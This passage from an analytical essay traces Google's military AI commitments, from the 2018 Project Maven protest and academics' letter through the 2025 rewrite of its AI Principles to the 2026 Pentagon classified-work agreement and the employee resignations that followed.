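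A better reason to give the letter some credit is that Google's executives had feared this kind of publicity from the beginning. In September 2017 Fei-Fei Li, the chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud, advised colleagues on how to announce the contract. "Avoid at ALL COSTS any mention or implication of AI", Li wrote, according to Business Insider, calling weaponized AI one of the most sensitive topics in the field and "red meat to the media". Li also worried about harm to the positive image Google Cloud had been building around "Humanistic AI". Conger, who had seen some of the emails, told PBS that executives discussed public perception at length and ethics much less.

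Eight months later the academics publicly asked Google to commit to "not weaponizing its technology". Li was one of the four executives they addressed, and the signatories included Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known researchers in Li's field, so somebody senior at Google probably noticed the letter. In late May, however, Li publicly cited personal principles, saying that working on any project to weaponize AI would be deeply against them. Asaro attributed Google's exit to concern for its image. In Stanford CIS's *Google pledges not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*, he says that the company's business depends on gathering users' data and that "they want people to trust them". The academics' letter could have added to that concern, but so equally could three months of critical press coverage, most of which came before the letter.

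The concessions also suggest that the letter played a small part. Google gave some ground on the employees' two demands, an end to Maven and a policy on warfare technology. It conceded nothing on the two requests the academics had added, which were to protect personal data from military use and to support a ban on autonomous weapons. Google did not support a ban even though the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had also been asking it to since March.

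The letter may have had more effect on the wording of the weapons pledge. Reports of Greene's April promise do not mention weapons, but by the end of May Google was saying its principles would rule out AI in weaponry. The academics published their letter between those dates, while the company was probably still settling the text. But the employees had asked for a broader ban weeks earlier, and Greene wrote that Google's leading AI researchers had helped guide the principles. Some of those researchers needed little persuading. Jeff Dean, who had signed the 2015 call for a treaty, voiced reservations during the Maven debate about using AI for autonomous weapons, though he supported selling services like Gmail to the military.

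The available evidence cannot separate the letter's effect from that of the resignations, because Gizmodo reported both in the same article on 14 May. Greene's word "backlash" could refer to staff, journalists, campaigners and academics, and in her 7 June post she mentioned "calls for Google to cancel" the contract without saying who had made them. None of these accounts describes executives discussing the academics' letter. It is also impossible to tell whether support from well-known researchers encouraged employees to keep up the pressure during the last 18 days. The letter probably added a little to a protest that would have ended Google's part in Maven without it.

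## What became of Google's commitments after 2018?

Google did not renew the Maven contract, as it had promised, but it kept some ties to the program. On 1 March 2019 The Intercept reported on an email in which Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, wrote that an unnamed technology company would take over the work and run some of it on Google's cloud. The company would use the "basic compute service, rather than Cloud AI", so Google would rent out computers but stop developing the image analysis. Walker added that Google's internal ethics review had approved the new contractor. Walker did not explain in the email which parts of Maven would run on Google's machines or what Google would earn.

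This arrangement fit the wording of the AI Principles, which covered only AI that Google itself designed or deployed. It fit less well with the academics' demand that Google stay out of military technology in general, because Google was still helping to run Maven in a small way.

### Military work under the 2018 principles

In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for JEDI, the Pentagon's $10 billion cloud contract. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its AI Principles, and that it lacked some of the government certifications the contract required. Turner (2026), in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, attributes the withdrawal to the principles alone. The missing certifications may have mattered as much, since Google was already unlikely to win. In December 2022 Google returned to large Pentagon cloud work as one of four suppliers in JEDI's replacement, worth up to $9 billion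 in total.

Google also worked for other governments. In 2021, it and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with Israel. Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, writes that the contract barred both companies from denying service to particular parts of the Israeli government. Google has said that the work is not directed at "highly sensitive or classified military workloads". But if Google can't deny service to part of the government, it has little power to enforce its own rules on how that part uses its technology.

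DeepMind had made stronger promises than its parent company. According to Turner, it joined Google in 2014 on the condition that nobody would use its AI for military purposes. In July 2018 DeepMind signed a public pledge to take no part in lethal autonomous weapons and to support nobody who builds, sells or uses them. The pledge also called on governments to outlaw such weapons. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, and Jeff Dean signed too. The pledge was very close to the academics' third demand, but it did not bind Google Cloud, which was selling DeepMind's technology to militaries. In 2024, according to TIME, nearly 200 DeepMind workers signed a letter asking Google to drop its military contracts, which they believed broke the company's own AI rules.

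### The rewriting of February 2025

On 4 February 2025 Google published new AI Principles, which Quartz describes as focusing on innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaboration. Google removed the section on applications it would not pursue.

| Subject | 2018 principles | 2025 principles |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | No AI for weapons or other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people | Exclusion removed |
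| Surveillance | No AI for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" | Exclusion removed |
| International law and human rights | No technologies whose purpose contravenes "widely accepted principles" of either | "Appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to align with the same principles |

The last row shows that Google replaced its 2018 list of things it would not build with a description of a process. An outsider could check a project against the list, even if its wording was loose, but only Google can judge whether its oversight was "appropriate" under the new text.

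Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, gave the company's reasons in a blog post. According to the Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025), they wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development" and that companies and governments with shared values should build AI that "supports national security". They also pointed out that AI had developed rapidly since 2018. Bicheno (2025) noted in *If you don't like Google's AI principles… well, it has others* that the post did not draw attention to the missing pledge.

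Critics doubted these reasons. Peter Fleischer, a former Google employee who had been proud of the original principles, suspected the company had seen a business opportunity. In *Thou shalt not kill, unless thou art an autonomous AI killing machine* (Fleischer, 2025), he asked which countries Google counted as democracies, and who would be accountable for the accuracy of the AI it built for their armed forces. Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google in 2023, said in an April 2025 interview that he was "very disappointed". He speculated that Google feared ill treatment by the Trump administration if it refused to make weapons, but said he had no inside information.

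Hassabis later told an interviewer that "nothing's changed about our principles", because the fundamental test had always been whether the benefits substantially outweighed the risk of harm. The 2018 principles did include that test, but the weapons pledge was a separate rule, and Google had removed it. Turner objects that a principle should commit a company in advance, so that the company can't later talk itself out of the commitment. Google's geopolitical argument, that it wished to help democracies, does not explain why it removed the weapons pledge, because the 2018 principles already allowed it to work with the military on cybersecurity, training and much else.

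### The 2026 agreement

Google moved further into classified work in 2025. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026), Google Cloud announced in May 2025 that its air-gapped hardware was authorized for classified Pentagon work, and that customers could use Gemini, its main AI model, at the Top Secret level. In 2018, the Group of Nine had refused to build an air gap. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded AI contracts worth up to $200 million each to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI.

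Turner writes that a January 2026 Pentagon memo gave the department's AI contractors 180 days to accept terms allowing any lawful use. Anthropic refused to give up its existing contract's limits on lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded by labeling the company a "supply chain risk" and ordering the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court. OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms.

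Google still turned down some weapons work after rewriting its principles. On 11 February it left a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, although it had submitted one of the successful proposals. It officially blamed a lack of "resourcing", but records that Bloomberg News reviewed show that the decision followed an internal ethics review.

On 27 April Google signed an agreement for classified work. The Information reported its main terms, which Turner quotes:

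1. The Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose".
2. Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.
3. The parties agree that the system "should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States, or for autonomous weapons and target selection, unless humans have "appropriate" oversight and control.
4. Google gets no right to control or veto the government's lawful operational decisions.

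The third term resembles the limits that Anthropic had defended, but experts told the Fortune reporter Beatrice Nolan that it places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Even if it were binding, it would allow autonomous weapons with "appropriate" oversight, much as the Pentagon's existing policy does. It would also protect only people in the United States from mass surveillance, whereas the academics were concerned about Google's users everywhere. Legal experts told Nolan that the law lets US agencies buy personal data from commercial brokers and feed it to AI systems, which in practice could amount to mass surveillance of Americans.

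Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the legal research group LawAI, read the agreement as letting the government do whatever it wants within the law. He said Google would have to remove any technical safeguard that got in the way. He thought OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee that the Pentagon would not use its models for certain kinds of domestic surveillance, and that Google's did not. But he cautioned that OpenAI had published only part of its contract, and that other clauses might undermine the guarantee. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a research professor at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, called Google's terms "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence.

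Google may also know little about what the Pentagon does with its models. Turner guesses that they run on isolated government servers that send nothing back to Google, and classified systems normally require such isolation. If he is right, Google cannot weigh the benefits of a particular use against its harms, the test that Hassabis called fundamental.

A DeepMind researcher told Nolan anonymously that models like Gemini are still too large and slow to run on a drone. The researcher was more worried about the precedent, because the Pentagon would expect the same freedom with more capable systems.

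### The employees' letter and the resignations

Employees had been organizing against such a deal for two months. In late February about 250 people at DeepMind and Google's research division signed a petition by Turner asking Dean, by then Google's chief scientist, to stop any deal that crossed Anthropic's two red lines. In April a larger group wrote to Sundar Pichai asking him to refuse all classified military work. They wrote that "these systems can centralize power" and that "they do make mistakes", according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026).

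About 600 people had signed the letter when it became public on 27 April. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reported that Google signed the agreement hours later. The researcher who spoke to Nolan said the letter eventually gathered around 1,000 signatures.

Google did not back down, and told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military and would continue to do so. Turner says the company never announced the agreement internally and that he learned of it late at night from a group chat. Managers reassured employees that Google was only giving the Pentagon access to its commercial models on "industry-standard" terms. "Industry-standard" was fairly accurate by then, because most of Google's competitors had agreed to similar terms.

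In early May DeepMind's British staff began an attempt to form what would be the first union at a leading AI laboratory, according to Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*. Others left:

- Turner resigned after the agreement and published his account in the summer.
- René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for Android's platform security, announced his resignation in June. Collins (2026), in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, reports that Mayrhofer considered the decision "unavoidable".
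- Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher who had said in April that he was "incredibly ashamed" of the deal, resigned in October. He told the BBC that Google's oversight was too weak for military and classified work.
- Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer, left on 20 October. She had stopped working the day after the Pentagon deal became public, using sick leave and holiday, according to Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. Her reasons also included Project Nimbus.

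The BBC spoke to several people who had left or were leaving over military contracts but gave no total. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026), which quotes the BBC's report at length, includes Liguori's complaint that her contract barred her for life from criticizing Google. Breese writes that Liguori's case later helped force a reversal on gagging former staff.

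In August, Dean also left to found a startup, Discovery Loop, with several colleagues. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of DeepMind that month to become Alphabet's chief scientist. Turner welcomed Dean's departure as consistent with the 2018 pledge, but acknowledged that no public information connects it to the Pentagon. Dean said he left for the fun and freedom of a startup.

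Google maintains that it still follows its AI Principles. In its annual report on responsible AI in February 2026, it wrote that its work "continues to be guided" by them, and in October a spokesperson told the BBC that Google checks public-sector contracts against the principles and its acceptable-use policies. Google may well be following the current principles, which no longer rule out weapons. Its claim would be much harder to defend under the 2018 version, at least if the Pentagon used Gemini to select targets.

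### Why the protest failed this time

Laura Nolan, the engineer who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened employees' position, and that companies now hope AI can replace some engineers. Fear of losing their jobs could help explain why the letter drew around 1,000 signatures, compared with about 4,000 for the employees' letter of 2018. This explanation applies less to the AI researchers who led the protest, since they could find work elsewhere. OpenAI's safety team, for example, approached Turner, who declined.

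Turner thought Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit but could not easily replace a few stars. He therefore focused mostly on Dean, who had publicly backed Anthropic by signing a legal brief. The two had lunch in March. Turner won't disclose what Dean said, but he doubts that Dean threatened to leave over the agreement, because its final terms contained no binding limits. Nobody has tested whether such a threat would work.

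Google's restrictions on internal communication after Maven also made organizing harder and probably kept the protest smaller, but they did not prevent it. The anonymous researcher said that some staff had never heard of the April letter. But Turner gathered 250 signatures in a day or two and could post criticism of the Pentagon in a DeepMind discussion channel, where more than 125 colleagues marked one message with a heart. Secrecy at Google also predated the restrictions, since the company had kept the Maven contract quiet.

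Google could also point out that its rivals had accepted the same terms. This argument had failed in 2018, when Google retreated even though Microsoft and Amazon were already doing military work. It was stronger in 2026 because OpenAI had already drawn much of the public anger. OpenAI's deal led to a customer boycott and at least one senior resignation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized for a "sloppy and opportunistic" agreement and promised to renegotiate parts of it, so public pressure could evidently still influence an AI company. The researcher told Nolan that by the time Google signed, executives seemed to hope people had moved on.

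Google risked only some revenue and goodwill by leaving Maven in 2018. By 2026, it had seen the government try to cut Anthropic, a competitor, off from every military contractor. Google had more to fear than most companies because it has many government contracts and faces antitrust cases. A judge later called the label the Pentagon gave Anthropic "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", but Google could not have counted on that.

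But the penalty can't be the whole explanation, because Google was moving in this direction before the Pentagon imposed it. Google had dropped the weapons pledge a year earlier. In a message to colleagues on 26 February, Turner cited press reports that Google had already accepted "all lawful purposes" for unclassified work and was close to a classified deal.

The 2018 protest may have given executives a reason to sign. The New York Times reported in March 2026 that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had left Maven, and feared that it "could bow out again". If Google wanted military business, it had to convince them that it would stay.

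The employees' demand was also harder to meet in 2026. In 2018 Google could satisfy most of them by letting a short contract expire. This time they had to stop a new agreement before Google signed it, but their main letter became public on the day of the signing, and after that only cancelling the agreement would have satisfied them.

The change in what Google's leaders wanted is the best supported by evidence of these causes, and the threat of punishment probably strengthened their resolve. Layoffs and closed mailing lists help explain the protest's size more than its failure.

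### Outside researchers in 2026

Neither Turner nor Beatrice Nolan mentions an academics' letter to Google like the one in 2018. The nearest equivalent in Turner's account is a statement that never appeared. On 25 February 2026, two days before Anthropic's deadline, Turner was at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI in Paris. He asked the association's founder, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had campaigned against autonomous weapons for a decade, to speak out and to involve the association.

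Russell told the closing session that the association would probably poll its members on supporting Anthropic, and called the Pentagon's conduct an "extortion racket". In a show of hands, nearly everyone was in favor. Turner says no poll or statement followed. According to him, Mark Nitzberg, the association's interim director, said that it needed more time and that joining the news cycle "has pros and cons", and later that Anthropic's own statement had made one from the association unnecessary. Turner accepts that the deadline was tight, but points out that Google did not sign for another two months.

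Turner also approached Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the academics' letter in 2018. Bengio's office replied that he would not make a statement and gave no reason. Bengio and Russell had both signed a September 2025 call for international limits on AI, including a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Turner therefore accuses them of supporting the principle but staying silent when a real case arose.

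This account comes only from Turner, who warns that readers cannot verify what he says about private conversations. Russell, Bengio and Nitzberg do not seem to have answered him publicly. They may have had reasons he did not know about, or acted in ways he could not see. The proposed statement would have asked for much less than the academics did in 2018. Russell described it as a defense of Anthropic's right to refuse. When Turner asked whether Google and OpenAI should refuse too, Russell answered that it seemed to be "up to them".
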